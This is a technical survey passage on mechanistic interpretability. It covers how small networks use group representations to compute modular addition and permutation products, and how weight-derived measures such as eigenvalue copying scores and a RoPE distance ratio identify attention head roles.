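For addition modulo 5, we can represent each number by a rotation of the plane. The number 1 becomes a turn of 72°, 2 becomes a turn of 144°, and so on. Turning by 3 × 72° and then by 4 × 72° makes one full turn plus 144°, which is the rotation for 2.

A representation is irreducible if no smaller nonzero subspace stays in place under all of its matrices. The rotations above are irreducible because no line stays in place under all of them. S5 also has a representation that shuffles the entries of a list of five numbers, but it is reducible because a list of five equal numbers never changes. Removing that direction leaves a four-dimensional irreducible representation called the standard representation. Every finite group has finitely many irreducible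 representations, or irreps, and all its other representations are combinations of them.

Irreps are invariant under a change of coordinates. A network could store the rotations in any plane within its activations, with the axes pointing in any direction, and still be using the same irrep. A change of coordinates also preserves the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) and its eigenvalues, which for rotations lie on the unit circle.

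### The Fourier algorithm for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right but failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

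Nanda and colleagues argue that the trained network adds by rotating. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into sin(w(a + b)) in a similar way.
3. The output matrices give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

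Suppose we want to add 1 and 2 modulo 5, using k = 1. The first step gives the points (0.31, 0.95) and (−0.81, 0.59), which lie at 72° and 144° on a circle. The second step gives (−0.81, −0.59), the point at 216°. The third step compares this point with the point for each possible answer. The table also shows the scores for k = 2.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
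| Score for k = 1 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Score for k = 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The right answer leads by 0.69 with one frequency and by 2.5 with both, because the wrong answers that score close to it at one frequency score lower at the other. Combining frequencies matters more with 113 possible answers, since the nearest wrong answers at any single frequency score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each corresponding to a different irrep.

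The weights fit this description closely. The matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The activations along these directions match cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), with at least 93% of the variance explained. Nanda and colleagues then changed parts of the network and measured the loss (the error that training minimises), which started at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷:

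| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas that use one frequency each | 3% higher |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 50% lower |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27, worse than guessing |
| Keep only the components of the logits at the five frequencies | 70% lower |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. This is good evidence that the network depends on these five frequencies and little else. The simplified network does slightly better than the original, so the two don't match exactly, but the differences are tiny in absolute terms.

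Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training. They repeatedly removed the five frequencies during training and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, this loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The network was therefore building the Fourier algorithm long before its test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed what the network had memorised.

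The second step multiplies sines and cosines, but a ReLU neuron only adds its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. The fitted formulas show that the products are present in the neurons' activations, but not how the neurons compute them. This gap in the explanation became important when researchers turned to larger families of groups.

### Traces of representation matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Fourier algorithm to every finite group. Their main network has separate embeddings for the left and right inputs, one layer of ReLU neurons and an output matrix. According to their account, it looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each possible answer c the score

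tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

where tr is the trace. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, and the trace is at its maximum. For rotations, the trace equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so modular addition is a special case.

For the standard irrep of S5, the trace is the number of objects that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus 1. The right answer leaves all five in place, so its trace is 4, while any wrong answer moves at least two objects and has a trace of at most 2.

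Chughtai and colleagues confirmed this account's prediction about the logits on a network trained on S5. The traces of two irreps, the standard irrep and the sign irrep, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The sign irrep records whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. When they replaced the logits with this approximation, the loss fell by 70%. The embedding matrices had a rank of only 17 out of a possible 120. The account requires exactly 17 dimensions, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign.

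Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on other groups, with different architectures and random seeds. The networks consistently used irreps, but which irreps they learned, how many, and in what order varied across training runs. A list of the irreps in one network may therefore not apply to another.

### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reproduced this setup on S5 and S6 in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group, and cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup that divide the group into blocks of equal size. For example, the 24 rearrangements in S5 that leave the object in place 1 unmoved form a subgroup, and the 24 that move it to place 2 form a coset of that subgroup.

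Stander and colleagues noticed that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place n, and the second moves the object in place m to place 5. If n = m, the two together move the object from place 1 to place 5. One neuron can check for this by using a table of values:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
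| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value v | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The neuron computes ReLU(v(n) − v(m)), which is zero when n = m. If n is 2 and m is 4, the neuron outputs 2 − (−2) = 4, which rules out every answer that moves the object from place 1 to place 5. ReLU turns negative differences into zero, so another neuron with the opposite signs has to detect those. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and ruling out enough of them leaves a single answer. This account doesn't involve multiplying matrices or taking a trace.

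To test it, Stander and colleagues intervened on the networks, and the results agreed with their account. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the trivial one and the whole group, so these networks can't be using cosets. These are the average accuracies over 128 runs:

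| Intervention | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Addition modulo 53 is a negative control for the coset explanation, and the interventions gave the same pattern of results there, so they provide little evidence for cosets and none against them. The result in the last row, for example, looks more specific to cosets than it is. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and in these networks the t/2 terms cancel when we sum over the neurons. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore just doubles the useful signal, whether or not the network uses cosets.

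### An account that combines the two

Wu and colleagues examined which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. They found that the networks rely on what they call a ρ-set, a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only permute. For the standard irrep of S5, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place. For S4, the set can be the four corners of a tetrahedron.

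Each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors b and b′ from the set. For inputs x and y and a possible answer z, its weights are, up to scaling,

activation = ReLU(b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′)
contribution to the score of z = −(b·ρ(z)b′) × activation

where a is a single vector that all the neurons for this ρ-set share. In S5, b·ρ(x)a can take only five values, because ρ(x) just rearranges the five vectors. These are the values v in the coset table. The coset neuron is therefore one of Wu and colleagues' neurons, and its table of values comes from the standard irrep.

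The complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. To see how their outputs combine, let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity only if z is the right answer. For the standard irrep, the total simplifies to

score(z) = S/5 − Σ_j ReLU(v(g(j)) − v(j))

where g(j) is the place to which g moves the object in place j, and S is the sum of the differences between all pairs of values. With the values above, S is 40, so the right answer scores 8. If g swaps places 1 and 2, the score is 6, and if it swaps places 1 and 5, the score is 0. Every wrong answer moves at least one object to a place with a higher value, so every wrong answer loses points.

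The score depends on x, y and z only through g, so it does not change when we multiply both x and z on the left by the same element, or both y and z on the right. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, and they found that trained networks approximately have it, although the architecture does not require it.

The earlier coset account explains why a neuron outputs zero when n = m, but it doesn't explain the other values or how neurons share them. Those values matter because an answer that wrongly swapped places 1 and 2 would score as well as the right one if both places had the same value. Cosets alone also don't explain why each neuron uses only one irrep, since a function that is constant on cosets can mix several.

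The trace account treats the ReLU step as a black box. Its main evidence, the match between the trace and the logits, doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. In the combined account, the score is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), and the trace is the special case in which the diagonal entries have equal weight and the others have zero weight. We would therefore expect the trace to match the logits well even if the network never computes ρ(ab).

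Both teams had nevertheless described individual neurons correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that a function that uses only one irrep and is constant on cosets must have the form a·ρ(g)b, with b in a ρ-set. They mainly add an account of how the neurons work together.

Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard irrep of S5 much more often than the sign-standard irrep, even though both have four dimensions. The size of the ρ-sets explains this difference. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard irrep and 10 for the sign-standard one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all irreps of S5, those with smaller ρ-sets appear more often, whereas dimension doesn't predict the order.

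### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed judging an explanation by the proof it makes possible. We can always prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a faster proof. They therefore score an explanation on how close the proven accuracy is to the true accuracy and on how much computation the proof takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) relates these scores to two general virtues of an explanation, accuracy and simplicity.

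The proof must remain valid even if the explanation is false. Otherwise, an explanation could simply state that the network is always right. To ensure this, Wu and colleagues' program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. For each input pair, it calculates the most that this lead could shrink in the real network, given the differences between the two sets of weights.
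4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

If the lead is 10 and could shrink by at most 6, the real network must give the right answer. If it could shrink by 12, the program can't prove anything about that pair, though the network may well be right.

Because the idealised network is bi-equivariant, the correct answer leads by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs of elements of S5, so the program only has to run the network on one pair. For a network with m neurons and a group with |G| elements, the proof takes time proportional to m|G|², compared with m|G|³ for checking every pair.

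Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and obtained these results:

| Basis of the proof | Mean proven accuracy | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

Few networks were close to the average for ρ-sets. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but it proved nothing for roughly half. The coset proof failed on every network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the trace account either.

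When they inspected the networks, they found that 45% did not fit the ρ-set explanation. (The same figure appears above by coincidence, for different networks.) In some, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron, and these tended to have higher losses and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The remaining 55% had a mean proven accuracy of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7 is 50.4, the other networks must have contributed almost nothing to the overall average. The proofs therefore distinguished quite well between networks that fit the explanation and networks that did not.

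The explanation fits other groups less well. By inspection, it did not fit 48% of the networks trained on S4 or 78% of those trained on A5, the group of even rearrangements of five objects. Missing pairs are more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group.

All the networks Wu and colleagues examined, including the ones they can't explain, had neurons that each used a single irrep and were nearly constant on cosets. Two networks can therefore use the same irreps and still combine their neurons differently, so an invariant that only lists the irreps isn't enough to determine the mechanism.

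Compact proofs also have weaknesses. A good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad one is only weak evidence against it, because the bound also depends on how researchers turn the informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset program may have been too pessimistic. Gross and colleagues found that small, unstructured differences between the real and idealised networks are a major obstacle, because the proof has to assume they add up in the worst possible way.

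The reported times also leave out the work of finding the explanation. For Wu and colleagues, this included running an unreliable clustering step several times and keeping the version that gave the best bound. This doesn't invalidate the bounds, but the whole process took longer than reported. So far, the method has worked only on very small networks, where checking every input takes about two seconds anyway.

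### Clock and Pizza

Networks trained on modular addition almost certainly place the numbers on circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found this pattern. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) argues that two networks can place the numbers on the same circle and then add them in different ways.

Clock is the Fourier algorithm described above. It multiplies sines and cosines, and its score for the right answer doesn't depend on which pair of numbers we add. Pizza adds the two points on the circle instead. If the points are at angles x and y, the point halfway between them is

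cos((x − y)/2) × (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

This point lies on a line through the centre at an angle of (x + y)/2. Doubling the angle gives x + y, which identifies the answer.

For example, modulo 5, the numbers 1 and 2 are at 72° and 144°, so their midpoint is at 108°. The numbers 0 and 3 are at 0° and 216°, and their midpoint is at 288°, directly across the centre from the first. Doubling 108° gives 216°, and doubling 288° gives 576°, which is also 216° after a full turn. The number 3 is at 216°, so both pairs give the answer 3.

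ReLU neurons can do this without multiplying the two inputs. Wu and colleagues describe a result by Yip and colleagues (2024), who found that networks use an approximation to the following formula. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and z is the angle for a possible answer:

Σ_φ cos(z + 2φ) × ReLU(cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ)) ≈ constant × |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

The last factor is the Clock score. The factor before it weakens the signal when the two points are far apart on the circle. It is 0.81 for 1 + 2 but only 0.31 for 0 + 3. Modulo 113, it can be as low as 0.014. A network therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs with a weak signal at one frequency have a stronger signal at another.

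We can therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the correct answer's margin over the other answers depends on the difference between the inputs. Knowing which irreps a network uses doesn't distinguish the algorithms, because both use the same ones.

Two papers from 2025 argue that trained Clock and Pizza networks are less different than this suggests. *On the geometry and topology of representations* clustered the neurons in each network and applied principal component analysis to each cluster's activations. In the Clock network, the Pizza network and a simpler network called MLP-Add, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the activations formed a disc, the shape we would expect from adding two points on a circle. The logits formed a ring of some thickness, whereas a pure Clock algorithm would produce a perfect circle. In a fourth network, MLP-Concat, the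 activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both types of network run an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each cluster of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the clusters together single out one. In a Pizza network trained on addition modulo 59, the neurons at frequency 15 that respond to a number also respond to the numbers about 4 above and below it, since 59/15 is about 3.93. These sets resemble cosets, although a group with 59 elements has no useful subgroups.

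I find the ring-shaped logits convincing evidence that the network labelled Clock doesn't run a pure Clock algorithm. The disc is weaker evidence that this network runs the same algorithm as the Pizza network, because two networks can arrange their activations in the same shape and still process them differently. To settle this, researchers would have to move an activation within the disc and check whether both networks' outputs change in the same way.

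### When symmetry forces weights to be representations

So far, the evidence that networks use irreps comes from inspecting them after training. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, reports a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues that derives irreps from symmetry instead. It has three conditions:

- The network's input is a function on a finite group G, which means it assigns a number to each element.
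- The function that the network computes determines its weights, up to a unitary change of coordinates (one that preserves lengths) at each neuron.
- The output stays the same when we translate the input, which means shifting it by an element of G.

For example, the input could be the brightness of five lights in a ring, and the output could be the same however we rotate the ring.

Under these conditions, the weights of each neuron form an irreducible unitary representation of G, up to a fixed linear map. If G is a group such as S5, in which the order of multiplication matters, these weights are matrices. If the weights are also orthonormal, they form the Fourier transform on G, and we can work out the group's entire multiplication table from them.

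The networks in this section don't meet these conditions. They take two group elements as input, and the right output changes when either one changes. They have a related symmetry, bi-equivariance, but it is only approximate. Their outputs also don't determine their weights. Wu and colleagues often found several neurons for the same pair of vectors, and only the sum of those neurons' contributions mattered. The theorem makes it less surprising that irreps appear in trained networks, but it doesn't prove that they must appear.

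More recently, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proved a theorem about training on the task itself. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, every neuron settles on a single irrep with probability one when training begins from a continuous random starting point. This irrep is never the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element. The theorem agrees with what Chughtai and colleagues observed in trained networks.

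Predicting which irreps a network will learn is harder. One of Levine's open problems is to find the probability of each possible set of irreps, given the group, the network width and the strength of weight decay. Ranking the irreps of S5 by the size of their ρ-sets gives the right order but not the probabilities, and nobody has proved that training must favour smaller sets.

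## Invariants of an attention head's weight matrices

Researchers could check the explanations of learned arithmetic neuron by neuron because the networks were tiny. A language model can have more than a thousand attention heads, so researchers would save a lot of work if they could tell what a head does by computing a number from its weights, without running the model. The best-known such number is a copying score based on eigenvalues. A newer one measures how much a head's attention can depend on the distance between tokens.

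### The eigenvalue copying score

A head copies if attending to a token raises that token's own logit. To look for copying, Elhage and colleagues multiply all the matrices on the path from a token, through the head, to the logits:

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

W_E turns a token into its starting vector in the residual stream, and W_U turns the final vector into logits. Each entry of M gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends to a particular token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues.

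An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens, for example one with positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular words. If its eigenvalue is positive, this combination raises the logits of plural words and lowers those of singular ones when the weights are plural-leaning, and does the reverse when they are singular-leaning. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, gives the formula for the score:

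copying score = Σ_i λ_i / Σ_i |λ_i|

The score is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A random matrix scores about 0 because its positive and negative eigenvalues roughly cancel. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying by this measure, and inspecting the individual entries of M also suggested this.

The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. We can therefore compute the nonzero eigenvalues of W_U W_O W_V W_E from the much smaller matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O, and they don't change when we change coordinates inside the head or in the residual stream. Swapping the factors can change a product's norm, however. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a diagram of the connections between heads because their software had made this swap when computing a norm.

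They also used eigenvalues to test their account of induction heads in a two-layer model. On this account, an induction head copies the token it attends to, and its attention matches the current token with the information written by the previous token head. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both the copying path and the matching path. This prediction could have failed, because the researchers had noticed these heads for their strong connection to a previous token head, and a strong connection could just as easily have had negative eigenvalues.

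### Positive eigenvalues without copying

Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them. Here is an example with two tokens, A and B:

| | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head attends to A | +4 | −2 |
| Head attends to B | +3 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the maximum, even though this head favours A whichever token it attends to. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here 4 − 1 = 3, so a positive score means only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

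The score can also change while the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose a head raises the logit of whichever token it attends to by 1 and leaves the other logit unchanged. Both eigenvalues are 1, and the score is 1. If we change W_U so that attending to either token also lowers both logits by 2, the predictions stay the same, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the eigenvalues become 1 and −3, and the score falls to −0.5. Subtracting the average logit before computing the eigenvalues removes this ambiguity.

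M describes only the direct path from a token's starting vector, but in a deep model, a head in a later layer also receives the output of earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues mention heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns. It isn't obvious whether a copying score should count these heads.

Even a correct copying score doesn't show how the head chooses what to copy. Adhikari trained tiny models on a version of the IOI task with six names. A model with one layer and one head learned to copy names, but it attended about equally to both names in the prompt and gave each a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads solved the task perfectly. One head had positive output-value eigenvalues and added both names to the output, while the other mostly added the right name and subtracted the wrong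 one. The copying score correctly describes what the first head writes, but the model gets the answer from the difference the second head creates between the two names.

*Copying Before Suppression*, a preprint from October 2026, uses weight-based copying scores to describe heads and interventions to establish whether they copy. It examines heads that write towards a repeated name, including one with a copying score of 0.674. The main test replaces the name information at the position a head reads from and checks whether the head's effect follows the new name. A head that merely favoured whichever name was repeated would fail this test.

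### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream before the first layer. Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which puts this information directly into the attention scores. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the score, so the score depends on the distance Δ = i − j:

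score(i, j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R(Δ) W_K x_j

R(Δ) rotates each plane at its own speed. In the standard version, the fastest plane turns by 1 radian (57°) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian, or about 6° over 1,000 tokens.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma 7B uses the fastest planes to build previous token heads. If all keys point in the same direction and the query is turned by one step, only the key one position back lines up with it. Most of the model uses slow planes instead. Barbero and colleagues suspect that these carry information about content, since two vectors that match in a slow plane still match when the tokens are far apart. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) supports this division, reporting that restricting which frequencies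 a model can use controls its accuracy on tasks that depend on position or on content.

### How ρ measures dependence on distance

Bento's ρ, from an extended abstract for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, summarises in one number how strongly these rotations can affect a head. (It is unrelated to the representations ρ(g) in the last section.) The matrix in the attention score splits into a fixed part and a part that varies with distance:

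W_Q^T R(Δ) W_K = G + P(Δ)
G = W_Q^T W_K
P(Δ) = W_Q^T (R(Δ) − I) W_K

G is the query-key matrix, and P(Δ) is everything that the rotation adds to it. ρ is the average squared ratio of their sizes:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's context length.

For a head with a single plane and W_Q = W_K = I, the squared entries of G add up to 2. If the plane turns by an angle θ, P has cos θ − 1 in both diagonal entries and −sin θ and sin θ in the others, so

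‖P‖² = 2(cos θ − 1)² + 2 sin² θ = 4(1 − cos θ)

and the ratio is 2(1 − cos θ). This is 2 at a right angle but only about 0.0001 at θ = 0.01. If we average over distances from 1 to 4,096, a head that uses only the fastest plane has a ρ of about 1.9, and one that uses only the slowest has a ρ of about 0.017. For comparison, a head with random weights and 64 planes would have a ρ of about 1. A very low ρ therefore isn't what an untrained head would have.

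RoPE also allows fewer reparameterisations, because an arbitrary change of coordinates inside the head generally interferes with the rotations and so alters the scores. ρ is invariant under the remaining reparameterisations, which rotate queries and keys together within each plane, or rescale one and undo the rescaling in the other.

The eigenvalues of G are invariant under any change of coordinates inside the head, which makes them less informative here. If we move all of a head's query and key weights from the fastest plane to the slowest, G doesn't change, but ρ falls from 1.9 to 0.017. The head's attention, which depended on exact distances before the move, now barely depends on them.

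### The test against induction heads

An induction head has to recognise matching content at any distance, so we would expect it to rely on slow planes and have a low ρ. Bento compared ρ with each head's score on the repeated-random-sequence test:

| Model | Spearman correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
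| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The correlations are fairly strong and have the same sign in all four models, but low ρ doesn't identify induction heads very precisely. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the 30% with the lowest ρ are about 300 heads. Duplicate token heads and name movers also match or retrieve content, and the definition of ρ doesn't distinguish them from induction heads.

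The p-values, all below 10⁻⁴⁰, make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint on query-key matrices, points out that heads in one model share the same training and layers, so each model should count as one observation in statistical inference. By that standard, Bento has four observations, one for each model.

A head's layer could explain part of the correlation, and Bento reports no control for it. Induction heads can't be in the first layer, and Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B uses high frequencies most in its first and last layers. If other models do the same, heads in the middle layers will tend to have both a lower ρ and a higher induction score, even if ρ and induction score are unrelated among heads in the same layer.

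*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies such a control by comparing heads only with others in the same layers. It finds that heads with the induction attention pattern have a stronger weight-level connection to previous-token heads in earlier layers. The strength of this connection is also closer to the mechanism, because it measures the link between the two heads that make induction possible.

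### Capacity and use

Bento describes ρ as a measure of capacity rather than use. A head may have a high ρ because it can respond to distance along directions that rarely occur in the residual stream. Such a head might ignore distance completely on ordinary text.

The mathematical guarantee applies only when ρ is zero. Every P(Δ) in the average must then be zero, so the head's attention scores don't depend on any of those distances for any input. The guarantee doesn't cover distances outside the average, such as 3. The head may also still depend on word order, because earlier heads may have written information about neighbouring tokens into the residual stream, as previous token heads do for induction heads.

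A trained head is unlikely to have a ρ of exactly zero, and a small value is a much weaker guarantee. If ρ is 0.01 over 13 distances, P could still be 36% as large as G at one of them. A head can also have a low ρ but respond strongly to distance if G is large mainly along directions that never occur in actual text, while P acts on directions that occur all the time.

ρ can also fall without any change in the attention weights, because softmax gives the same weights when the same amount is added to all of a query's scores. Suppose every residual vector contains the same constant, and the head uses it to add such an amount through a plane that barely turns. In the one-plane example at a right angle, ‖P‖² is 4 and ‖G‖² is 2. If the constant contributes an entry of 10 to G, ‖G‖² becomes 102, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 0.04. Bento acknowledges this problem and argues that weight decay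 discourages large components that don't affect the output. That makes the extreme case less likely, but the attention pattern still doesn't determine ρ.

### Using ρ to choose heads for context extension

Bento also tried a practical application. YaRN is a method that rescales RoPE's frequencies so that a model can handle longer texts. Bento applied it with a scaling factor of 4 either to every head in Mistral-7B or only to the half with the highest ρ, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

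| Heads changed | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| Half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

Changing half the heads did less damage than changing all of them, but we would expect that from almost any half. Bento reports no comparison with a random half, which would have been the obvious control. Both versions were far worse than the unchanged model, and the longest test fell within Mistral's original context length, so the experiment doesn't show that either version extends that length.

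The results fit the idea that ρ measures sensitivity to rotation. Measured in log perplexity, the scale of the training loss, changing the high-ρ half caused 57% of the full damage at 512 tokens and 93% at 4,096. Changing only the low-ρ half would be a better test, since this should do little harm if the idea is right.

*AdaRoPE* (2026) gives independent reasons to treat heads differently. It reports that learned frequencies gave higher accuracy than fixed ones on a simplified retrieval task, and that the frequencies RoPE effectively uses depend on the target window size. The paper uses these results to argue for choosing frequencies head by head, but they don't support choosing them by ρ.

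### Removing the part that a measure describes

Li went beyond correlation by removing parts of query-key matrices. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, whose score stays the same when the two input vectors are swapped, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign. The ratio of the antisymmetric part's norm to the whole matrix's norm measures how directional the head is. This ratio is about 0.71 for a random matrix, so Li compares heads with that value instead of zero.

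In GPT-2 small, previous token heads tended to be more directional (a correlation of 0.47) and induction heads less so (−0.50). Li had predicted the opposite for induction heads. None of these query-key measures was significantly related to copying through the output-value matrix, so how a head matches tokens is a poor guide to whether it copies them.

The ablation results didn't match the correlations. Removing the antisymmetric part from one head at a time did little harm on ordinary text. But removing it from one induction head raised the loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77, so this part can be essential even though it tends to be smaller in induction heads. None of the spectral measures that Li tried predicted which heads depended on this part, with correlations of about 0.1 or less.

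Li also removed the part of a previous-token head's score that distinguishes forward from backward distances in three models with RoPE, and this eliminated induction in all three. The equivalent test for ρ would be to switch off the rotation in one head at a time and check whether high-ρ heads are affected more. Bento reports no ablation guided by ρ.

Finally, Li trained two-layer models with penalties against particular spectral properties. The models still learned induction under every penalty, but took longer. In Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, the spectral pattern appeared at the same time as the behaviour, not before it. Li therefore calls the pattern a fingerprint, meaning that it can help identify a head but isn't required for the head's function.

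### Spectral Probe-Circuits

A spectral measure can still help decide which heads to examine. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) combines one with a behavioural test and an ablation. Unlike the copying score and ρ, this measure requires running the model, ideally at many points during training.

For each head, Xu collects the outputs on about 2,000 inputs, computes the singular values σ_k of the resulting matrix, and calculates the participation ratio:

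PR = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k), where p_k = σ_k² / Σ_m σ_m²

PR is 1 if the outputs all lie along one direction and 20 if they spread equally over 20 directions. Adding up PR − 1 over training, on a logarithmic scale, gives high values to heads whose output varies with the input for a long time. This sum doesn't show what those heads do, so Xu also measures where each head attends, and treats a head as an induction candidate if it attends to the right token at least 50 times as much as uniform attention would. Xu then ablates the candidates together and compares the result with ablating other heads from the same layers.

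PR isn't invariant under every reparameterisation of the head. Xu computes it before W_O, so stretching one direction in W_V and undoing this in W_O can change PR without changing the model. If the outputs are spread equally over two directions, stretching one tenfold reduces PR from 2 to about 1.06. Measuring the outputs after W_O would avoid this.

The spectral step's best result comes from a 51-million-parameter model that learned to recall a codeword mentioned earlier in a story. In one training run, PR rose from about 2 to over 20 in four first-layer heads as the model learned the task. Ablating them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four other first-layer heads left it at 85%. In another run, the spectral step picked four heads in later layers, and ablating these reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%. But ablating the first-layer heads with the same numbers as in the first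 run, which the spectral step hadn't picked, reduced accuracy to 25%. Since head numbering is arbitrary, other first-layer heads might have had the same effect, and Xu lists no control for this.

In larger models, the attention test does most of the work. It found 11 induction heads in Pythia 410M, only three of which were among the top 30 by the spectral measure. Ablating the top six spectral picks reduced accuracy on an induction task from 3.7% to 2.1%, whereas ablating all 11 heads reduced it to zero. The results for three models with about a billion active parameters also rely on heads chosen by the attention test:

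| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Without the induction heads | Without random heads from the same layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

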